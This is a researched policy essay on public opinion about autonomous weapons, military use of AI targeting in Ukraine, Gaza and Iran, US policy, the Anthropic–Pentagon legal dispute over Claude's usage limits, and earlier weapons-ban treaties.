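Survey experiments can isolate the effect of security stakes, which votes cannot do because countries such as Poland and Ireland differ in far more than their borders. Researchers write several versions of one story, for example about an army choosing between two drones, and change a single detail, such as whether an enemy already has the weapon. Each respondent reads one version, chosen at random. With enough respondents, the groups will be much alike in age, politics and everything else, so a sizeable difference between their answers must come from the changed detail.

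### What ordinary polls find

Supporters of a treaty usually cite ordinary polls, which put the same question to everyone. The political scientist Charli Carpenter ran an early one in the United States, and openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* gives figures from it. Campaigners later commissioned larger ones. The table's 2018 figures come from Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, its 2019 figures from Stop Killer Robots' *New European poll shows 73% favour banning killer robots*, and its 2020 figures from Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). The two newest polls come from organisations with other interests. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with American competitiveness, and published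 the results in Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. The last row comes from *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) by ITIF, a technology think tank.

| Date | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,000 in the US | Autonomous weapons in general | 55% opposed |
| December 2018 | 18,795 in 26 countries | Using them in war | 61% opposed, 22% in favour |
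| October 2019 | Ten European countries | Working towards an international ban | 73% in favour |
| December 2020 | 28 countries | Using them | 62% opposed, 21% in favour |
| April–May 2025 | 3,128 in the US | Developing them for use in conflicts | 48% opposed, 39% in favour |
| Early 2026 | US | Developing and deploying them | 21% in favour, 49% for research only |

Public opinion differs widely between countries. In 2018, Indians supported using the weapons by 50% to 37%, and Israelis split evenly at 41%. Governments evidently do not just follow public opinion on this issue. Brazil's public was the third most supportive in the poll, although its government is one of the treaty's main advocates, while 60% of Chinese respondents were opposed.

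A more recent international survey found less hostility. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7 (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention scored lowest in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. The question described a *defence* system, which probably sounded more acceptable than "use in war", the Ipsos wording.

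### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

In June 2022, 999 American adults read a scenario in which a UN-mandated force is fighting the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force's commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a remotely piloted drone, whose pilot selects the targets, or an autonomous drone, which selects them itself. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) varied what respondents learned about the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents.

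| Information about the risk to civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | Roughly 13% |
| Slightly higher for the piloted drone | Roughly 60% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | Roughly 65% |

The last three shares follow from the odds ratios in the paper. At 7%, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone are 7 to 93, or about 0.075. Learning that the risks were equal doubled these odds, and learning that the piloted drone was slightly worse multiplied them by another 10.2, to about 1.5, or 60%. Only the second increase is well supported. The first disappears when the researchers weight the sample to match the American population, and the difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

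Telling a fifth group that the risks were equal and that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians made no significant difference. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely to choose it. Campaigners and diplomats have spent years on accountability, but it seems to have little influence on what the public prefers.

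Another 300 people read the story without any risk figures and guessed them. On average, they put the risk of hitting the wrong people at 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. This helps explain why ordinary polls find so much opposition. When a question leaves out accuracy, many respondents assume an autonomous weapon would kill more civilians.

The prospect of fewer civilian deaths changed people's choice in this experiment. Many supporters of a ban want fewer civilian deaths too, so the result does not show that people abandon their principles for military advantage. In the survey of perceived differences, people who expected the autonomous drone to be better at accomplishing the mission were more likely to choose it. But that is a correlation among about 160 respondents, because the survey did not vary the drone's effectiveness at random. Respondents also had to choose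 between two air strikes. Those who answered "neither" still had to pick a drone afterward, so the main results count even people who opposed the whole operation as preferring one of the two.

### When a rival has the weapon

*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) tested the effect of security stakes more directly in two experiments with American respondents. Respondents were more willing to develop autonomous weapons when other countries or armed groups were developing them, and more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, stated the first finding strongly in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, saying that moral qualms "go away" once adversaries develop and deploy the technology.

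Gallup's 2025 figures suggest that some opposition to autonomous weapons disappears if other nations develop them first. Vigers and Lall report that under this condition, support for American development rises from 39% to 53% and opposition falls from 48% to 32%. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) adds that strong support roughly doubled, to 25%. The shift is large, but about two-thirds of the original opposition remained. These figures are also weaker evidence than an experiment, since Gallup seems to have asked the same people both questions. Respondents could see what had changed and may have felt that a new condition called for a new answer.

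The kind of enemy may matter less than whether a rival has the weapon. Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which the opponent was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the enemy's identity had no significant effect, while information about targeting errors moved opinion in much the same way in all four countries. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. The study, listed on IFSH's page *Dr. Ondřej Rosendorf* as *Mind over Metal*, appeared in February 2026 and addresses an old complaint that experiments on this subject relied on American respondents and terrorist opponents. If opposition simply shrank as the danger grew, the two versions should have produced different answers, because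 an aggressive state is normally a graver threat than a terrorist group.

More basically, the rival condition doesn't measure support for a treaty. Gallup asked whether the United States should build a weapon that others are already building, whereas a treaty would require it to give up the weapon on condition that others do too. Someone can sensibly support both, just as a government can keep nuclear weapons while its rivals have them and still want everyone to disarm. The 2019 YouGov poll asked about an international ban, which the Gallup poll did not, but it left out rivals. The shift in opinion is therefore better evidence of what voters would tolerate if a treaty broke down or a major power stayed outside it than of whether they would support one. This is still a serious weakness for a ban, since Russia and the United States might well stay outside.

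### A moral limit for some people

Carpenter and Horowitz disagreed about what such experiments measure. The question matters legally because the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war, refers to the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners argue that public revulsion therefore counts against autonomous weapons. Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected to using Horowitz's scenarios as evidence of public conscience. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that a plain poll mixes people's views on autonomy with their views on weapons in general, and that his conditions resembled the arguments people would hear in a real debate.

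Polls are the better guide to what people think now, and experiments to what they might think after a government has made its case. But an experiment's scenario makes respondents accept a claim they might reject in real life. If a defence ministry announced that its new drone makes fewer mistakes than a pilot, many people would not believe it, and opposition would fall by less than it did in the experiment.

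People's stated reasons for opposing autonomous weapons also don't show whether their opposition would hold when security is at stake. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, as Rosendorf and colleagues report, 66% of opponents said that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, and only 42% worried about technical failures. Yet in the American experiment, a small difference in the failure rate changed a majority's choice. Respondents with stronger concerns about human dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone overall, but this relationship was no longer significant when the piloted drone was more dangerous.

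Even so, roughly a third of respondents chose the human pilot after learning that this would put far more civilians at risk. Some of them may have doubted the figures, but their choice is the closest the experiment comes to showing a fixed moral limit. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from two American surveys. Moral conviction is common, but opponents have different reasons, and some would change their minds depending on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Many people's opposition is therefore conditional, and advocates of a ban would be unwise to treat the 61% in the Ipsos poll as a permanent majority.

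The moral objection is also narrow among those who hold it. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who reject lethal autonomy on principle were less likely to accept the fully autonomous system, but their views on the six military uses taken together were about the same as everyone else's. *Adopting AI* (2023), a study of American surveys from 2018 and 2020, similarly found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive than others of every autonomous application in the study except weapons.

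Recent polls suggest that Americans prefer to keep people involved without giving up the technology. Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that 75% want meaningful human judgement in decisions to use lethal force. In the think tank's poll, 71% agreed that the United States should still research and develop AI-controlled weapons to understand the technology and defend against it, but only 21% wanted to deploy them. A government could satisfy most of these people with a rule that required human control but allowed research to continue. The text that survived in Geneva is similar, as the rule against manufacturing was among the first provisions dropped.

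### Soldiers, legislators and the general public

There is little evidence on people who are closer to the decision than the general public. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter 2013) found that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than other Americans, and active-duty troops most of all. But a sample of 1,000 Americans contains very few active-duty troops, and the survey predates the war in Ukraine. Researchers have also run an experiment on British members of Parliament, but it tested whether automated nuclear launch systems make threats more credible, so it provides little evidence about support for a ban.

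Officials may not respond to a scenario as voters do. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found substantial gaps between elites and the public in support for nuclear and chemical strikes, according to Rosendorf's profile at the Peace Research Center Prague. The 14-point change among Gallup's respondents might therefore be larger or smaller among diplomats, or go in the opposite direction.

Voters can still limit what a government does, though many have no settled view on the details. In March 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked about 2,200 people what the US government should do if an AI company refuses to let its technology be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In the results (*ARI MC AI Military Use Survey topline*, 2026), 41% would negotiate limits or safeguards, 12% would force the company to comply, 16% would ban it from doing business in the country,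 and 31% were not sure. A government that makes a confident security argument could persuade some of those who are undecided.

### The experiment that would test the precedent argument

None of these studies gave participants information about civilian AI bans before the questions about weapons. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) varied the degree of autonomy, and the other experiments varied error rates, accountability or the enemy. They can therefore show that security considerations change opinion, but not whether a civilian precedent makes opinion more resistant to those considerations.

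The closest available evidence counts against the precedent argument. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who expect AI to benefit society are much more willing to see armies use it. But people who see AI as a danger to jobs, elections or humanity were also slightly more supportive of military AI, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The researchers suggest that some respondents consider AI powerful and therefore fear falling behind. If so, the worries that lead a country to ban civilian uses of AI could also make its voters want autonomous weapons. This is only a correlation, however, and believing that AI is risky is different from knowing that a law already forbids some uses of it.

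A direct test would need four groups. Half the respondents would read a short, accurate description of the EU's bans on social scoring and other uses of AI. The other half would read a text of the same length about a neutral part of the same law, such as its timetable, so that the mention of the EU alone could not explain a difference between the halves. Within each half, some would learn that a rival power is building autonomous weapons and some would not. Everyone would then say whether their government should join a binding treaty against such weapons.

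| | No rival mentioned | A rival is building the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | A | B |
| Text about civilian bans | C | D |

If A to D are the shares supporting the treaty, C − A is the effect of the precedent when little is at stake, and D − B is its effect under threat. The precedent argument holds only if D is clearly higher than B. If C exceeds A but D equals B, the sceptics are right that the precedent works only when security is not at stake. Both differences could also be negative, because people who learn that the EU has banned dangerous AI may think the problem is solved.

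Researchers would need about 3,100 people in each of the four groups, or some 12,500 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap between the two effects at the usual significance level. Detecting a 10-point gap would take a quarter as many. A fifth group could read about the bans together with the clause that exempts armies and intelligence services.

The same respondents could then answer a question about frontier AI, such as whether their government should join an international limit on training the most powerful systems. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The people polled had to weigh safety against speed, but they did not have to imagine China going faster, the condition that changed so many answers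 about weapons.

Repeating the study with legislators would be harder, because few parliaments could supply hundreds of participants. Researchers could instead get more data from each legislator by asking them to compare several pairs of draft treaties that differ at random in whether they cite a civilian ban, which rivals have signed and how inspectors would check compliance. They could then estimate how many rivals' missing signatures, if any, citing a civilian ban makes up for.

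## What armed forces and their AI suppliers did without a treaty

No treaty on autonomous weapons binds armies, so how much they leave to software in practice gives some idea of how much restraint exists without one. The evidence is uneven, because armies and manufacturers have reasons both to exaggerate what their weapons can do and to keep it secret. The conduct of AI suppliers is easier to document. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, sued the Pentagon in March 2026 after a dispute over usage limits, and the lawsuits made public much of the correspondence between them.

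### Weapons that attack on their own in Ukraine

Most of the "AI drones" in Ukraine do not meet the expert group's definition of a LAWS, because a pilot still chooses the target. Typically, the pilot flies a small drone by video link, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software then steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation can raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army can get most of this benefit without letting the drone choose its own targets.

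A few weapons seem to go further. In October 2023 New Scientist reported that the Ukrainian company Saker had confirmed that its Scout drone had carried out a small number of strikes without human oversight. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. If these statements are accurate, both drones fit the definition.

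Neither statement is strong evidence, because a manufacturer gains by advertising its product and an intelligence service gains by warning about the enemy's. Engineers can identify the onboard computer from the wreckage, but will struggle to establish whether the drone or its pilot picked the final target. The best-known earlier case had the same problem. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that one had attacked a person in that mode. Some weapons in Ukraine have probably chosen their own targets, but nobody outside the two armies has shown that this is routine.

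Companies in countries that ban some civilian uses of AI also build AI-enabled weapons. In February 2025, the month the first bans in the EU's AI Act began to apply, the German company Helsing announced that it would make 6,000 HX-2 attack drones for Ukraine. Helsing says that a human operator stays "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. An operator in the loop approves the attack, while one on the loop watches and can stop it. The AI Act requires neither because it excludes weapons.

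### Software that recommends targets in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran used AI mainly to find targets for people to approve. Crews or remote pilots then carried out the attacks with ordinary weapons. Such software falls outside the expert group's definition of LAWS, so a treaty limited to those weapons would not restrict it.

The main account of the Israeli system is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), in +972 Magazine. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender, a program that rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 in about five working weeks. The officers said the army knew the program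 was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. Six credible witnesses who took part in the work gave detailed accounts. But the 20-second review time is one officer's recollection, and only the army's records could show how long a typical review took.

The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Maven system, made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, although many people would have worked on the list at once and could have prepared much of it before the war. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence,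 ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

An analyst working without AI could also have relied on an old file about a building, so the strike alone does not show that the software caused the deaths. A human approved the targets in both wars, at least formally, but approval can mean very little when it takes seconds or rests on information the approver cannot check. If the Geneva talks produced a rule that required only a person's approval, it would permit attacks approved in this way.

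### What the American directive requires

The US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. Even American officers have overstated how strict it is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an army colonel who wrongly said in 2021 that the policy required a person "within the decision cycle" to authorise an attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) complained that officials and foreign leaders were still citing this non-existent rule after the Pentagon updated the directive in 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, describes that update as the first major one.

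The directive instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", so the level can vary with the weapon and the situation. Developers must test a system under realistic conditions and show that it works as intended against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them.

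The drone that hunts air-defence vehicles by a stored signature would need both approvals, but a drone that a pilot has locked onto a tank would not, because the directive classifies it as semi-autonomous. The directive also exempts certain defensive systems that an operator supervises, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles.

The review may have had little practical effect. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to need review, which would suggest some restraint, or officials had waived the review, as the deputy secretary may do "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the updated directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks, although it accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having policies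 and procedures.

The directive is also only an internal policy, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells security agencies how to use AI. It orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. In late July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still arguing about what the update should contain. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

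Commentators disagree about which way the administration is moving. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) reads the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs of greater caution about advanced AI. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster, revokes some of President Biden's restrictions and places accountability with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators. Both readings can be right, since a government can worry about the security of powerful models and still want its military to use them.

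The Pentagon has started to reorganise around autonomous weapons. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a twelfth combatant command on 30 September. Two months later, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the officials in charge set near-term deadlines for establishing it. The command will give part of the military an institutional interest in autonomy before any treaty exists, which will probably make a later ban harder to obtain. Its creation does not show how much human control its weapons will have.

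### Whether practice lowers the standard

In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that armies can change the accepted standard of human control without anyone negotiating it, because norms come from repeated practice as well as from treaties and public debate. An army automates part of a task because people are too slow at it. The operator's role shrinks to approving what the system proposes, and few people object. Engineers and military lawyers come to see this smaller role as normal and design the next system around it. By the time diplomats define human control, practice has already lowered the standard they write down.

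Air defence is the main example in their later work. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen. The system had mistaken both aircraft for missiles, and crews with little time and poor information trusted it. Armies improved their procedures afterwards but kept highly automated air defences, and governments seldom mention these systems when calling for human control over weapons.

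The wording from Geneva strengthens this argument. If control only has to be "appropriate" or "feasible", lawyers will probably judge a new weapon by what competent armies usually do, so common practice will determine what the words mean. The same is true of the directive's "appropriate levels".

However, armed forces have also shown some restraint. They have let air-defence systems fire at missiles and aircraft for decades, but have mostly not given weapons the same freedom to hunt people. In Ukraine, pilots still seem to choose most targets, even though a drone that needs no pilot would be very useful to both sides. Violations also do not automatically change a legal rule. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that conduct inconsistent with a rule can confirm it if other states treat the conduct as a breach. This ruling helps less with autonomous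 weapons, because states have not yet agreed on a general rule of human control that an army could break.

The restraint in Ukraine may also be due only to unreliable software, in which case armies will need fewer pilots as the software improves. Until researchers find an army that has reliable software and still keeps people in charge of choosing targets, Bode and Huelss have the better explanation of where practice is heading, but they have not proved that it will get there.

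### Two limits on Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was a more direct test, because it began with a military customer that wanted a written restriction on two uses of AI removed. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out most of the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to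 $200 million.

In the fall of 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

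Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits in his emails to the Pentagon. He argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. That limit might therefore lapse once the models improved, much like the restraint of the armies in Ukraine. The limit on surveillance was meant to fill a gap in the law, because he thought AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also said that dropping its limits would contradict the values that led its founders to start the company. In the court's account, it did not rely on any country's ban on civilian uses of AI.

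The Pentagon's case was about who decides how the military uses AI. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on 24 February that their concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. After the court ruled, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, defended this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". That is a reasonable worry for a commander who may need the software during an operation. It would justify choosing another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to make that switch easier.

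### The Pentagon's response

At the same meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk treated it as a danger to national security, while using the Act treated it as essential. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

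At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone doing business with the military to have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the Pentagon, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

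The war on Iran began the day after the President's order, while the Pentagon was still using Claude. The Maven system reportedly ran on Claude at the time (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school in Minab. Neither of Anthropic's limits prohibited software that recommends targets to people. The restriction at the centre of the dispute therefore did not cover one of the most consequential publicly known military uses of Claude.

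Anthropic could not have enforced its limits by technical means either. The limits for military users existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model. If an officer had broken the limits, the company would probably have found out only from a leak, a contractor or the press.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The company therefore had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

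| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on risks from adversaries to military systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 supply chain security act |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the Pentagon's and President's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
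| View of the motive | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In California, Judge Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, although the Pentagon had warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

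The judges in Washington deferred more to the government. In April they had stressed that they would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Judge Gregory Katsas's September opinion, in which he found "ample support" for the view that Claude presented a risk under the 2018 act. He noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supports AI regulation.

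The courts' disagreement about motive affects what the case shows about whether AI prohibitions hold when national security is at stake. If Judge Lin is right, the Pentagon could have accepted the two limits, or at least a quiet compromise over them, and punished Anthropic mainly for arguing in public. The case would then show more about how this administration treats critics than about security. If the D.C. Circuit is right, the Pentagon found the restriction itself unacceptable. The same judges had already written in an April order that Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

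The record supports parts of both accounts. Michael's memo justifying the designation says the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and rose further when the company became "hostile" in the press. The emails of 4 March suggest a compromise on the terms was still possible. But Hegseth had made "any lawful use" a condition of every contract before the dispute became public, so the Pentagon evidently disliked such limits whoever proposed them.

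Anthropic won the right to keep its restrictions without the government punishing it for defending them, but neither judgment would make the Pentagon respect them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stated that the department remains free to choose its AI supplier and may lawfully end its contracts with the company.

### What the other suppliers accepted

The Pentagon soon found alternatives to Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break, and Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted an "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days earlier.

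OpenAI said that it had the same concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons and that its agreement guarded against both. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but that the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI added that it would supply the models only through the cloud, which makes it harder to install one aboard a drone. In an internal memo that became public, Amodei called the safeguards that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater".

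The cloud restriction is a technical obstacle to some weapons, but OpenAI's contractual promise forbids only what the rules it refers to forbid. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can revise it. If an army wanted to use an AI model to assign targets to a group of drones without human approval, Anthropic's contract would have forbidden it unless Anthropic agreed to change the contract. OpenAI's clause could allow it once the system had passed the Pentagon's own review.

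Employees of two rival companies, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, though only in their personal capacities. Their employers had commercial reasons not to support Anthropic, since they could win any contract it lost.

In June the President made the response to Anthropic a general policy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. Observers widely connect this provision with the dispute. The memorandum also forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", as Crowell & Moring notes. This ban would not satisfy Anthropic, which objected that mass surveillance with AI may be lawful.

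The designation under the 2018 act is still in force. Michael said in early September that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk despite Judge Lin's ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). After the D.C. Circuit agreed with the Pentagon, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic had told the California court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if all the measures took effect.

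The full appeals court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Anthropic argued in its petition that the September decision exposes any American company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

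### How a law would differ

When a restriction on AI conflicted with a security demand, the government removed the supplier that insisted on the restriction. A sceptic about the precedent argument could fairly cite this case, but the restriction was a contract term, which a government can easily escape because it binds only one seller, and only while the buyer agrees to it. Although Anthropic kept its promise at great expense, the Pentagon could still buy from OpenAI.

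A statute would bind the Pentagon and all suppliers. It would also address the Pentagon's main objection, because elected legislators, not a company, would set the limit. The government asked for all *lawful* uses and never claimed a right to unlawful ones, so if Congress banned the use of AI in weapons that attack without human approval, the ban would apply under every one of these contracts without renegotiation. But Congress has passed no such ban. It could also exempt the military from any AI law it did pass, as European legislators did, and the deference of the judges in Washington suggests that courts might be slow to enforce a vague rule during a war.

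The case is also a single dispute under one administration, and even under that administration it could have ended differently. The Pentagon used Claude under the same two limits for much of 2025, when Hegseth was already in charge, and negotiations began when officials asked for new terms. Judge Lin found no sign that the limits had caused dissatisfaction with Claude's performance before then.

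## Earlier weapons bans that states accepted, refused or left

Governments have signed several treaties giving up a type of weapon, so talks can produce a ban even when national security is at stake. Five of these bans are useful comparisons for the autonomous weapons talks because they differ in how much armies lost, which powers joined and how well the ban held.

| Ban | Military value at the time | Members | Checks on compliance | Since then |
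|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Doubtful, because germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side | Almost every state, including the major powers | No inspections | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme; no member has left |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Considerable against people without masks, much smaller against a prepared army | Almost every state, including the major powers | Declarations and international inspections | Members destroyed the stocks they had declared; Syria used the weapons after joining; no member has left |
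| Blinding lasers (CCW Protocol IV), 1995 | Small | 111 states in 2025, including the US, Russia and China | None in the protocol | No confirmed use in war of a laser built to blind |
| Anti-personnel mines (Ottawa), 1997 | High, in the view of most armies | 162 states, but never the US, Russia or China | Members' own reports and campaigners' monitoring | Most members complied; five left in 2025 and 2026 |
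| Cluster munitions (Oslo and Dublin), 2008 | High against troops and vehicles spread over a wide area | 112 states, but never the US, Russia or China | Members' own reports and campaigners' monitoring | No confirmed use by a member; Lithuania left in 2025 |

ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives the current membership of the mine treaty, and DanChurchAid (2026), a Danish aid organisation that clears mines, gives that of the cluster munitions treaty.

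### What armies gave up

Armies gave up very little when states banned blinding lasers. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compare the campaigns against these lasers, mines and autonomous weapons. They report that militaries in roughly thirty countries took an interest in lasers from the 1960s on, partly because a laser can disable a tank by destroying its sensors. The same laser can also blind the crew. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever weapon was used. The United States and Britain wanted to ban only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and the American position prevailed in a closed meeting. Armies therefore kept their laser range finders, target designators and the lasers that attack sensors.

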